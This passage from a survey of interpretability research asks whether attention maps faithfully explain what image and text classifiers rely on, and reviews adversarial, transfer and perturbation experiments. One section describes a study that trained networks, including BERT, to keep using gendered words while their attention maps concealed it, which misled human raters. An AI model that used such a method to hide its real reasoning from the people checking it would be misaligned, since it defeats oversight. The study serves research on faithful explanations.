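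Removing the highest attention weight usually changed the output more than removing a random one, as one would hope. But in roughly 84% to 90% of the texts, neither removal changed the decision of the recurrent models with two levels of attention (first over words, then over sentences). This is partly because the texts are redundant. For example, a question about sport may contain several sentences that each reveal the topic.

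Serrano and Smith then removed weights, starting with the highest-ranked, until the decision changed, and compared the attention ranking with others. If another ranking changes the decision after fewer removals, the attention ranking does not identify the smallest set of states that the decision depended on. One alternative ranked the states by the gradient of the decision with respect to each attention weight. In ten of the 16 models that mixed neighbouring words, this ranking needed fewer removals than attention for more than half of the texts. In all 16, it needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as it needed more.

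The results depended heavily on the amount of mixing. In recurrent models, the decision often stayed the same until most of the weights were gone. In models that used convolutions, where each state drew on only two words to either side, the decision changed much sooner. With no mixing, attention ranked the states about as well as gradients or better, although the product of the two often did better still.

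### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no network had produced the alternative maps. Jain and Wallace had set the weights separately for each text, whereas a trained network computes the weights for every text from one set of parameters, which it learned together with its other layers. An average film review has 179 words and the classifier reduces them to one number, so a free search unsurprisingly finds other weights that give the same result. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests and applied them to recurrent networks that choose between two classes.

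They first trained networks with equal weights on every word, to see whether the task needed attention. On news articles the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, barely changed (0.964 with attention and 0.960 with equal weights). On the diabetes task it fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They dropped the two news datasets, reasoning that a map explains little if the network does as well without attention. The test helps in choosing tasks, but the network with equal weights is a different network and may solve the task differently.

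Next they trained eight networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. The maps stayed fairly similar for short film reviews, while those for patients without diabetes varied a lot. That makes it less meaningful that an adversarial search found a very different map for those patients. But if retraining produces a different map, a doctor also shouldn't read the map as a fact about the disease, even if it correctly describes one network.

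For the third test they took the weights out of the recurrent network and put them into a simpler one, which processes each word without access to its neighbours. If the weights mark informative words, they should help this network too. The fourth test produced alternative weights in a stricter way than before, by training a complete second network $a$ to imitate the predictions of the original network $b$ while using different attention:

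$$\mathcal{L}=\mathrm{TVD}(\hat y_a,\hat y_b)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\alpha_a\,\|\,\alpha_b)$$

TVD is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities. KL measures how far apart the attention weights are, and a larger $\lambda$ rewards a greater distance between them. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores with weights from each source.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
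|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial recurrent network | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the original weights than with weights it learned itself, so the original weights were not arbitrary. The adversary's weights mostly helped little, and on film reviews the network did worse with them than with equal weights.

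However, the adversary classified long film reviews about as well as the original, with an F1 score of 0.905 against 0.902, even though their maps diverged by 0.615 on average. On the diabetes task, a divergence of 0.409 did not lower the score, but a divergence of 0.646 lowered it from 0.775 to 0.690. So, for at least some tasks, whole networks can have very different maps and make nearly the same predictions, although such networks are harder to find than alternative weights for a single text.

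The adversary's failure as a guide is harder to interpret. A recurrent network can carry the evidence from "waste" over to its state at "was" and then put its weight there. That weight would correctly reflect the evidence in the state, but it would be useless to a network that sees only the word "was". The third test therefore shows whether the weights fall on informative words, as most readers of a map assume they do, but not whether the map is faithful to what the recurrent network did.

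Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguish between *an* explanation and *the* explanation. Suppose a review calls a film both "dull" and "a waste", and either is enough for a negative label. A map that highlights "waste" gives an explanation, and a second map that highlights "dull" doesn't make the first one false. Jain and Wallace anticipated this and argued that a model should then highlight every plausible explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter concede that their adversarial models should concern anyone looking for one true account of a decision. Their distinction defends the bright parts of a map better than the dark parts, because viewers tend to take a dark region as one the network did not need, which assumes the explanation is the only one.

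Later work on text suggests that the answer depends on the task and the training. *Staying True to Your Word* (2020) reports that, on newsgroup posts, an ordinary model lost 14.1 points when its attention weights were shuffled, while a model also trained to predict masked words lost 66.0 points. The two were about equally accurate before the shuffle. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that, on question answering and inference between sentences, training an adversary failed to produce different weights.

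### Training a network to hide what it uses

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, went further than an alternative map and trained networks whose own maps were misleading. This is the experiment on gendered words mentioned earlier. The researchers added a penalty to the training objective,

$$-\lambda\ln\Big(1-\sum_{i\in I}\alpha_i\Big)$$

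where $I$ is the set of words that should receive no attention. If those words hold half the weight, the penalty is $0.69\lambda$, and if they hold 1%, it is $0.01\lambda$.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. Most of the surgeons in the data were men, and most of the other physicians were women. An ordinary recurrent network put 50.3% of its attention on gendered words. With the penalty, this fell to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. A network trained on biographies without those words reached only 93.3%, so the penalised network was evidently still using them. The method also worked on BERT, even after the researchers blocked the exchange of information between gendered words and the rest of the text. It sometimes reduced accuracy. On a sentiment task, the recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6%.

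Three graduate students looked at 50 examples from each version of the recurrent network. With the ordinary maps, they judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions. With the manipulated maps, they judged that it had influenced none, and they rated those maps almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 out of 4, against 3.00). Three people is a very small sample, but the drop from 66% to zero is large.

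Pruthi and colleagues found two ways that networks got around the penalty, using a task where pronouns determine the label. When they set the remaining weights on pronouns to zero, the recurrent network still classified over 99% of texts correctly, because neighbouring states already contained information about the pronouns. A network with no recurrent layer fell to about 50%, because it had relied on longer pronoun vectors to offset the low weights. Vision transformers could in principle get around such a penalty in either way.

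### Giving a new network another network's attention

Unlike these text classifiers, a vision transformer has many layers of attention, and changing the weights in one layer leaves the others in place. An attention gate that is the only route to the classifier is closer to the text setup because it weights the features only once. If mixing features makes attention harder to interpret in images, as it does in text, gates on coarse features should be harder to interpret than gates on fine ones. The text experiments make this likely but do not test it.

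Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, ran an image experiment that resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's third test. They started with a large vision transformer, the teacher, which had learned without labels to fill in missing patches of photographs. A second network of the same design, the student, started with random parameters. For every image, the student used the teacher's attention weights in all layers and heads, and it learned everything else from the ImageNet labels.

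| Training method | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| From scratch, no teacher | 83.0% |
| Copying the teacher's attention weights | 85.1% |
| Learning to imitate the teacher's attention weights | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning all of the teacher's parameters | 85.7% |
| Copying attention weights from an untrained teacher | 72.7% |

Copying the teacher's attention weights alone gave most or all of the benefit of its training, while copying weights from an untrained teacher substantially lowered accuracy. Copying was less effective when the new images were unlike the ones the teacher had learned from. On photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist 2017, copying reached 69.1% accuracy, compared with 75.9% for fine-tuning and 49.7% for training from scratch.

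This is good evidence that attention weights hold useful information, but it gives little support for using the attention map as an explanation. The student received the full set of weights, which Li and colleagues put at about 10 million numbers per image, while the map usually shown has 196. The weights also came from a network trained without labels. For a given image, teacher and student have the same attention map, yet the teacher fills in missing patches and the student names the object. The map therefore cannot show which features either network extracts from a bright patch or how it uses them. The student's features were no more similar to the fine-tuned teacher's than were those of a network trained from scratch.

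Attention transfer also does not help with every teacher, a limit that the first experiments did not reveal. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 20 teachers from 11 model families. Seven families helped the student, but the other four, which include CLIP and DINOv2 with and without registers, made it up to 5.1 percentage points worse than training from scratch. The students lacked components that those teachers had, such as learned factors that scale each layer's output. When the researchers added these to the students, with random starting values, all four families helped.

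Li and colleagues copied the attention weights for each image, whereas Qin and colleagues copied and froze the parameters that compute them. Frozen parameters produce the teacher's attention weights only if the layers also receive the teacher's features. Qin and colleagues' other method, in which the student learns to imitate the teacher's attention, avoids this problem but failed for the same four families. In the cases they examined, though, the student matched the teacher's attention almost perfectly in the early layers and poorly in the last three. The failures therefore don't show that the teachers' attention was useless, because the students never fully reproduced it.

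Qin and colleagues also tested whether attention transfers better when the teacher's final map locates the object in a photograph more accurately. DINOv2 scored 69.8% for locating the object and CLIP 68.9%, but both made their students worse, while DeiT scored 51.6% and improved its students. How well a map locates the object is evidently a poor guide to whether another network can use the underlying attention.

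Attention transfer trains a new network using the attention weights, which is different from changing those weights in a finished classifier. Jiang and Dravid moved the class token's attention in finished models, but they did it by moving large activations, which also changed the tokens' contents.

### Small image changes that move the map

Instead of changing the weights directly, an attacker can change the image and let the network compute new ones. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, show examples where slight changes to a picture shift the map away from the object. They propose a "faithful ViT", which has to meet two conditions for every image $x'$ within a distance $R$ of the original $x$. The predicted probabilities must stay close, and so must the brightest positions in the map:

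$$\frac{|T_k(x)\cap T_k(x')|}{k}\geq\beta$$

Here $T_k(x)$ is the set of the $k$ positions with the highest attention. If seven of the top ten positions are still in the top ten after the change, the overlap is 0.7.

Hu and colleagues' method adds random noise to the image, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean up noisy images), and passes the result to an ordinary vision transformer. It repeats this several times and combines the results. The noise is meant to drown out the attacker's changes. They also give a mathematical guarantee that links the amount of noise to the radius $R$.

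In their main experiment, the attacker could change each pixel by up to 8/255, about 3% of the brightness range. The researchers compared the maps with human outlines of the objects and measured the share of pixels that each map correctly assigned to object or background. For a standard vision transformer, this share rose from 0.73 to 0.76 with the method, using maps that combined attention with gradients and other relevance scores. The raw attention map scored 0.65 without the method.

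Kurek, Trejter and colleagues (2025), in *[Re] Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers*, repeated part of the work and found the same general trend, with a rise from 0.73 to 0.77 on that measure. But every method they tested scored lower than in the original on at least one measure. For raw attention, the noise and cleaning raised the score slightly for a standard vision transformer (from 0.64 to 0.67) but lowered it for DeiT (from 0.66 to 0.60). Running time rose more than tenfold in some cases. They used an outdated version of the code, which may explain part of the difference from the original results.

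They could not confirm two of Hu and colleagues' theorems as stated. One needed only a strict inequality in place of "less than or equal to". The other contains the guarantee about noise. They found its proof insufficient, revised the theorem and wrote their own proof.

Kurek and colleagues also object to the name, and would call the result a "robust ViT". They are right, because neither condition in the definition connects the map to the reasons for the prediction. A network whose map always highlighted the centre of the picture would perfectly meet the condition on the map, whatever its classifier relied on. Agreement with human outlines doesn't establish that connection either.

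As with rotation, an unstable map isn't necessarily unfaithful. The attack in these experiments, projected gradient descent, normally searches for changes that make the network misclassify the image, and a network that now labels a cat as a dog has probably used the image differently. There is more reason to doubt a map that changes while the prediction stays the same, but the network may still have reached that label in a different way. The attacks do show a practical risk, since someone who can make invisible changes to an image may be able to influence what a user sees in the map.

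### What a swap of weights can establish

If swapping attention weights leaves the output unchanged, more than one map can produce that output, but the original map may still describe the trained network accurately. Suppose two simple networks each compute a weighted sum of three patches, with weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The patch values are 2, 2 and 2 in the first network and 0, 0 and 20 in the second. Both networks output 2, and swapping the first two weights changes neither output.

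In the first network, each patch contributes in proportion to its weight, so the map is accurate. In the second, the map is badly misleading because the brightest patch contributes nothing and the darkest contributes everything. The swap gives the same result for both networks, so it doesn't show whether a map is accurate.

The manipulated networks of Pruthi and colleagues are stronger evidence because they computed the misleading weights themselves, but the researchers had trained them to do so. Testing whether an ordinary image classifier's map is misleading requires leaving its attention mechanism intact and changing the image, for example by removing the regions that are bright on the map and checking whether the prediction changes.

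## Experiments that remove parts of the image

Perturbation tests check an attention map by masking regions of the image in the order the map ranks them and recording how the prediction changes. Most of these tests are done on vision transformers, where the regions are usually patches.

### How the test works

In the deletion test, a researcher ranks the regions of an image from brightest to darkest on the attention map, then masks them one by one in that order, leaving the earlier ones masked and recording the classifier's new probability each time. Suppose an image has four regions and the classifier initially gives "cat" a probability of 0.9. If the probability falls to 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of regions masked is 0.30 (the average of each pair of neighbouring values, times the step width of one quarter, added up). A small area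 is good because it means the probability fell early.

The researcher can also remove the darkest regions first. If the probability then goes from 0.9 to 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, the area is 0.70. Here a large area is good, because removing the lowest-ranked regions should have little effect on the prediction. Some researchers subtract the brightest-first area from the darkest-first area, which gives 0.40 in this example. A random ranking scores zero on average, because reversing it gives another random ranking. Another common version, insertion, starts with a blank image and restores the brightest regions first.

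These tests depend only on how a map ranks the regions. Weights of 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 get the same score as weights of 0.90, 0.07, 0.02 and 0.01, so stretching a map's contrast doesn't change its score. The tests also mask the pixels under a bright spot, which are the pixels a viewer would take to be important. If the spot comes from a high-norm token on empty sky, masking the sky will probably have little effect on the classifier's output, and the map will score badly.

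A deletion area means little on its own because it depends on how confident the network was on the original image and on how masking affects its output in general. The useful comparisons are between maps of the same network, with a random ranking as the baseline.

### Attention rollout and methods that add gradients

The simplest map to test is the one people usually show, the class token's weights in the last layer. Attention rollout tries to account for the earlier layers too. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, defined it as

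$$\hat A^{(l)}=\tfrac12\,\bar A^{(l)}+\tfrac12\,I,\qquad R=\hat A^{(L)}\hat A^{(L-1)}\cdots\hat A^{(1)}$$

where $\bar A^{(l)}$ is the attention matrix of layer $l$ averaged over its heads. The identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection. The class token's row of $R$ is the map.

In an example network with two layers, a class token and two patches, the class token in the last layer puts a weight of 0.8 on patch 1 and 0.2 on patch 2, so the last-layer map gives patch 1 four times the weight of patch 2. In the layer before, the class token puts 0.2 on patch 1 and 0.8 on patch 2, and both patches attend only to patch 2. Rollout gives patch 1 a weight of 0.25 and patch 2 a weight of 0.50 (the remaining 0.25 stays with the class token), because much of what patch 1 passes on came from patch 2.

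Rollout assumes that every skip connection carries exactly half the information, which is clearly wrong for some networks, such as the giant DINOv2 model described above. It also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward layers. Abnar and Zuidema call these simplifying assumptions and advise caution.

The original tests of rollout were on text. A small transformer read the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. The tests measured each word's importance by replacing one word at a time with a placeholder. In the last layer, the rank correlation with these measurements was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. The improvement was much smaller for a larger model that classified the sentiment of film reviews, where the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

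Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020), in *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization*, object that rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens and cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. Gradient-weighted attention addresses the second problem. For a class score $y_c$, a common form is

$$G^{(l)}=\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial A_h^{(l)}}\odot A_h^{(l)}\right)^{+}$$

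where $\odot$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry and the plus sign replaces negative results with zero. If one patch has a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of −2, and another has a weight of 0.1 and a gradient of 3, the products are −1 and 0.3. The patch with the larger weight disappears from the map, because increasing that weight would lower the score. Some versions use only the last layer, and others combine the layers in the manner of rollout.

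Chefer and colleagues themselves proposed relevance propagation. It starts with a relevance of 1 at the chosen class and works backwards through the network. At each step it divides the relevance $R_i$ of an output among the inputs in proportion to what they contributed. If $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $j$ to output $i$ (the input's value times the layer's weight for it), the input receives

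$$R_j=\sum_i R_i\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{ik}^{+}}$$

The plus signs again replace negative values with zero, so only positive contributions count. If three inputs contribute 3, 1 and −2, the first receives three quarters of the relevance, the second one quarter and the third none.

A simple proportional rule can produce extreme relevances at skip connections. If the skip path contributes 1,000 and attention contributes −999, the sum is 1, but the rule would give them relevances of 1,000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues rescale the shares so that neither path receives a negative total or more than the amount being distributed. They then multiply the relevance of each attention weight by its gradient, keep the positive part, add the identity matrix and multiply the resulting matrices across layers.

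Gradient-weighted attention and relevance propagation are saliency maps, strictly speaking, although they start from attention weights.

### Regions that count against the answer

A high attention weight may mark a region that made the network *less* sure of its answer. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, checked how often this happens. They took the item $x^*$ with the largest weight in an explanation (ignoring its sign), removed it and measured the loss of confidence in the original answer $\hat y$:

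$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

The explanation fails if the weight and $\Delta C$ have opposite signs. Attention weights are never negative, so a raw attention map fails whenever removing its top item makes the network more confident.

The researchers used text tasks and visual question answering, in which a network answers a written question about a picture. They did not test ordinary image classifiers. In one example, a network correctly answered "donut" when asked what a girl was eating. Removing the 10% of image regions that received the most attention *raised* its confidence in that answer by 0.12. The table gives the share of failures on restaurant and shop reviews (Yelp), news articles (AG News) and questions about pictures (VQA 2.0).

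| Explanation | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight times gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
| Weight times size of gradient, without its sign | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Weight times sign of gradient, without its size | 16% | 18% | 27% |

Using either the sign or the size of the gradient helps, and using both removes most of the failures. But the gradient's advantage was smaller in transformers, and in a separate experiment on text, most methods failed more often as the researchers added layers.

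The test counts any rise in confidence as a failure, whether it is 0.001 or 0.5. Removing a region that has no real effect could shift the confidence slightly in either direction, so such regions would fail about half the time. Many of the 40% of top regions that failed may therefore have mattered little, rather than being strong evidence against the answer. The result still counts against treating the brightest region as the reason for the answer.

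Su and Luo (2026), in *What Helps—and What Hurts*, proposed a method called BiCAM that keeps the negative values, so its map can also mark the patches that count against a label. Its score for patch $t$ is

$$m_t=\sum_l\sum_h\alpha^{(l)}_{h,t}\left(v^{(l)}_{h,t}\cdot g^{(l)}_h\right)$$

where $v$ is the patch's value vector and $g$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to what head $h$ passes to the class token. This closely resembles the term $\alpha_t(w_c\cdot v_t)$ in the simplified network discussed earlier, with a gradient in place of the readout vector. The sum covers the last eight of the network's twelve layers, and the method softens the attention weights slightly before using them.

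Su and Luo tested it on a base-sized vision transformer with 196 patches. They set the patches to zero one at a time, in both directions, and subtracted one area from the other. AGCAM, in the table below, is an earlier form of gradient-weighted attention. VOC and COCO are collections of photographs that often contain several kinds of object, and they used a two-class version of each.

| Map | ImageNet | VOC | COCO |
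|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Relevance propagation | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| AGCAM | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| BiCAM | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.44 |

A random ranking would score about zero, so rollout carries some information on all three datasets. It falls much further behind on VOC and COCO than on ImageNet, probably because it gives the same map for an image whichever object is being explained. This matters less on ImageNet, where most photographs show one main object.

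BiCAM's lead over AGCAM is small and depends on the settings. On VOC, softening the attention weights more would have raised BiCAM's score from 0.46 to 0.49, and using all twelve layers would have raised it to 0.47. Su and Luo instead kept the settings whose maps overlapped best with the labelled objects. I would not read much into differences of 0.02 or 0.03 here.

### Random maps that pass the test

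A good test should give a poor score to a map made of random numbers. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, found that the usual perturbation tests often do not. Largely the same group proposed the correction for token length and direction described earlier. They tested ten explanation methods and random maps on three vision transformers, using ImageNet and two datasets of small images. By several standard measures, the random maps did about as well as, and sometimes better than, serious methods, including relevance propagation.

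For example, the researchers removed pixels from a photograph of a linnet, a small finch, in three separate orders, given by relevance propagation, raw attention and a random map. In all three cases, the network's confidence had dropped by more than 0.9 once 30% of the pixels were gone. All three maps therefore got high scores, although the random map had nothing to do with the network.

The order of removal also mattered. The integrated gradients method performed best when the researchers removed the most important pixels first, and worst when they removed the least important first.

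Wu and colleagues blame the practice of removing regions cumulatively. By the time the test reaches the darkest regions, the bright ones are already gone, so it never compares the two directly. Their alternative, the Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient or SaCo, divides the pixels into $K$ groups of equal size, from brightest to darkest, and masks one group at a time. Let $s_i$ be the total brightness of group $i$ on the map and $d_i$ the drop in confidence when only that group is missing. Then

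$$F=\frac{\sum_{i<j}\sigma_{ij}\,(s_i-s_j)}{\sum_{i<j}(s_i-s_j)}$$

where $\sigma_{ij}$ is 1 if the brighter group caused at least as large a drop as the darker one, and −1 if it did not. Suppose three groups have these values:

| Group | Brightness on the map | Drop in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.10 |

A is brighter than B by 0.3 and brighter than C by 0.5, and it caused a larger drop than either, so these differences count as +0.3 and +0.5. B is brighter than C by 0.2 but caused a smaller drop, so this difference counts as −0.2. The total is 0.6, and dividing it by the sum of the absolute differences, 1.0, gives a SaCo of 0.6. A perfect order scores 1, a completely reversed order scores −1, and random maps average zero.

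On ImageNet, with ten groups, the researchers compared four ways of building a map from attention weights:

| | Without gradients | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| All layers | 0.25 | 0.46 |

Adding gradients made the larger difference, roughly doubling the score of the last-layer map. Combining the layers also helped in both columns. The raw last-layer map scored the lowest of the four, though better than chance.

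These scores depend on the number of groups. With five groups, raw attention scored 0.32 and the best method 0.60; with twenty, the scores fell to 0.14 and 0.37. Masking one group at a time can also miss features that substitute for each other. If either eye is enough for the network to recognise an owl, removing one eye changes almost nothing, so both count as unimportant under SaCo. Cumulative removal would reveal their importance once both eyes were gone.

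Some measures fail to separate any of the methods. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) compared 13 explanation methods on eight convolutional networks, transformers and hybrids, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs. For a measure called faithfulness correlation, they masked random sets of 224 pixels and checked whether sets with higher values on the map caused larger drops in the class score. Every average lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while scores for individual images typically varied by about 0.23. The methods did not differ significantly ($p=0.57$). The masks may have been too small, since 224 pixels are less than half a percent of a 224 by 224 image.

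A related measure masked 448 pixels at a time in the order of the map. On the base-sized vision transformer, rollout scored −0.12, the lowest of the 13 methods. This is only weak evidence against rollout, because the highest score was just 0.09 and the differences between methods across the networks narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The researchers could not test rollout on the other transformers, which have no class token from which to read the map.

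### What to put in place of a missing region

The main objection to perturbation tests is that masked images look unlike anything in the training data. If confidence drops when black squares cover parts of a photograph, the cause may be the loss of evidence the network relied on, or it may be the unfamiliar squares themselves. The linnet example suggests that this unfamiliarity can account for much of the drop.

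*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured how much the choice of mask matters. The classifier sorted breast MRI scans into those with no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one, and the deletion tests used 116 scans and four kinds of masking. "Black" and "white" are extreme values outside the range of the scans. Attention masking stops the other tokens from using the patch, so the patch drops out of the computation without being replaced. Lower areas under the deletion curve are better.

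| Masking | Random ranking | Best saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.346 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 |
| Lowest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 |
| Attention masking | 0.512 | 0.336 |

The best maps scored about the same in every row, but the random ranking's score changed. Black patches destroyed the network's confidence almost regardless of where they were, so a random order scored nearly as well as the best map. With attention masking, the network stayed confident much longer when random patches were removed, and the gap between the best map and the random order grew from 0.01 to 0.18. This is good evidence that some of the random maps' success comes from how the patches are masked.

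Attention masking is probably the best option for transformers, though a network trained on complete images may still react oddly to missing patches. Convolutional networks can't use it, because every pixel needs some value.

A fill that changes the image less can create the opposite problem by leaving the evidence in place. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, studied a small vision transformer that classifies defect patterns in maps of silicon wafers, where each pixel shows whether a chip passed or failed. The background outside the wafer has the value zero, so setting pixels to zero is a fairly natural way to remove them. With this fill, the deletion area was 0.21 for rollout, 0.37 for last-layer attention, 0.48 for a random ranking and 0.49 for Grad-CAM on the same network.

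When the researchers blurred the pixels instead, rollout's area rose to 0.69, and Grad-CAM on a convolutional network had the best area of any combination of network and map, at 0.56. They suggest that a blurred cluster of failed chips is still recognisable as a cluster. That seems right, and it would worsen the score of a map that points precisely at the defect. But the blur comparison didn't include a random ranking, so it doesn't show whether rollout still beat chance.

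Attention maps also did worse on photographs of manufactured objects, where the networks were pretrained on ImageNet and then trained to spot defective items. The areas were 0.86 for last-layer attention and 0.77 for rollout. RISE, which covers the image with thousands of random masks and averages them according to the network's confidence, scored 0.66 on the same transformer. On the wafer maps it had scored 0.09, far better than rollout. The test somewhat favors RISE, because both work by blanking out parts of the image. Even so, RISE did worse than Grad-CAM on the other three networks in the photograph experiment.

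As another remedy, Liu and colleagues averaged their results over three ways of removing an item. Poolpol and colleagues describe Hooker and colleagues' method, which removes the highlighted pixels from the training images and retrains the network so that masked images are no longer unfamiliar. Several explanation methods then did little better than random rankings. But retraining produces a different network, which may learn to use evidence that the original ignored. The result shows whether the highlighted pixels held information that the rest of the image lacked. Even if they held no such information, the original network may have depended on them.

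Another approach, ROAD, fills the gaps with values meant to keep the image close to the training data. But no fill solves every problem. If a mask follows the outline of a bird exactly, the network may recognise the bird from the shape of the hole.

### Which maps do better than chance

The table lists the tests that have a random ranking as a baseline, either because the researchers measured it or because its average score is zero by design. The last column gives the best map that combines attention weights with gradients.

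| Test | Better score | Random | Last layer | Rollout | With gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, ImageNet | Higher | 0 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| Su and Luo, ImageNet | Higher | 0 | not tested | 0.27 | 0.38 |
| Su and Luo, VOC | Higher | 0 | not tested | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Jia and colleagues, wafer maps, zero fill | Lower | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.21 | not tested |
| Poolpol and colleagues, breast MRI, attention masking | Lower | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.34 |

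Last-layer attention beat chance in all three tests that included it, and rollout did in all five. Rollout was clearly better than last-layer attention on wafer maps, slightly better on ImageNet and no better on breast scans. Maps that used gradients ranked first in every test that included them. Relevance propagation also did well, but gradient-weighted attention beat it in the tests by Wu and colleagues (with ten groups) and by Su and Luo.

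Gradient-based maps have an advantage partly because they are computed for a specific class. Poolpol and colleagues removed this class information by averaging the maps over all three diagnoses. The area for their best gradient-weighted attention map rose from 0.34 to 0.41, the same as for raw attention. Grad-CAM, which had tied for first place, rose to 0.48, making it worse than raw attention. So raw attention seems to be a reasonable guide to which patches matter to the network in general, but a poorer guide to why it assigned one label rather than another. A map that includes gradients is a better choice for the latter.

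Such maps also need testing, preferably with a kind of masking that wasn't used in designing them. This is especially important for *FocusViT* (2026), which combines attention with gradients and chooses its layers by how well they score on a measure of faithfulness. A good score on a similar measure is then partly a result of that selection.

All of these results concern self-attention and may not apply to attention gates. Jia and colleagues included a convolutional network with gates in their audit, but they ran the deletion test on its Grad-CAM heatmap, which did no better than a random ranking (0.49 against 0.50). They showed the gates' own maps only as pictures.

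## Comparisons with human annotations and judgement

Perturbation tests involve no people, so they cannot show whether anyone can read a map or learn from it. To find out, researchers compare maps with areas that experts have outlined or with records of where people looked, and they ask specialists to rate the maps. These methods all measure plausibility. Astronomers make a less formal comparison when they check a radio galaxy classifier's map against the features they would use themselves. A more practical test is whether a map helps people predict a network's answers or notice its errors.

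### Boxes drawn by medical experts

The simplest score is the pointing game, which measures how often the brightest point of a map falls inside an expert's box. The score doesn't depend on the rest of the map, and it tends to be higher for large boxes, since a random point falls inside a box covering 40% of the image 40% of the time.

The overlap score from the ultrasound study (the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover) takes the map's extent into account, but it needs a rule for turning a map into a region. One rule keeps the brightest 5% of pixels and draws the tightest box around them. A stray bright patch in a corner can stretch this box across the whole image. The box also covers at least 5% of the image, so if the expert's box covers only 1%, the overlap cannot exceed 0.2.

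Chung, Won and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Visual Explanations of Attention Maps for Transformer-based Medical Imaging*, used both scores. They trained base-sized vision transformers to detect colon polyps, breast tumours, inflammation of the oesophagus, and abnormalities in bone X-rays. For each task, one network started from random parameters and three from parameters pretrained on ImageNet. The pretraining used labels, DINO (the method of Caron and colleagues), or MAE, which learns to fill in missing patches. DINO and MAE don't need labels. In each dataset, medical experts drew boxes on 50 images that showed disease.

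The table gives the results for the class token's attention map in the last layer. The first number in each cell is the share of hits in the pointing game, and the second is the average overlap.

| Task | No pretraining | With labels | DINO | MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colon polyps | 0.96 / 0.45 | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.68 / 0.54 | 0.96 / 0.67 |
| Breast tumours | 0.18 / 0.04 | 0.30 / 0.04 | 0.52 / 0.07 | 0.36 / 0.07 |
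| Oesophagus | 0.98 / 0.36 | 0.88 / 0.59 | 0.96 / 0.43 | 0.82 / 0.59 |
| Bone X-rays | 0.40 / 0.19 | 0.94 / 0.47 | 0.90 / 0.41 | 0.76 / 0.35 |

Attention maps did well on the oesophagus and, after pretraining, on bones, but badly on breast tumours, where the overlap was close to zero for every network. Small tumours may partly explain this, given the limit the 5% rule imposes. No kind of pretraining was consistently best.

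Chung and colleagues also tested Grad-CAM and relevance propagation, which they call the Chefer method. Across the twelve pretrained networks, the average share of hits was 0.47 for Grad-CAM, 0.70 for attention and 0.71 for relevance propagation, and the average overlap was 0.27, 0.39 and 0.44 respectively. Relevance propagation had a higher overlap than attention in all twelve. Chung and colleagues recommend attention maps for finding the single most important location and relevance propagation for other purposes.

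These scores are a poor guide to the networks' accuracy. The oesophagus network without pretraining recognised only 61% of diseased cases, but its map hit the box in 98% of the annotated images. Unless those images were unusually easy, the map must often have hit the box when the network gave the wrong answer. The polyp network pretrained with labels was 99.7% accurate, but its map missed the polyp in 64% of images. That network may have used the polyp's surroundings, or its map may have poorly reflected what it used. Comparing the map with the boxes cannot show which explanation is correct.

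Chung and colleagues acknowledge that large boxes inflated the scores for the oesophagus and bones, and recommend precise outlines instead. Outlines would measure plausibility more accurately, but they would still not measure faithfulness.

### Filtering attention and comparing it with gaze

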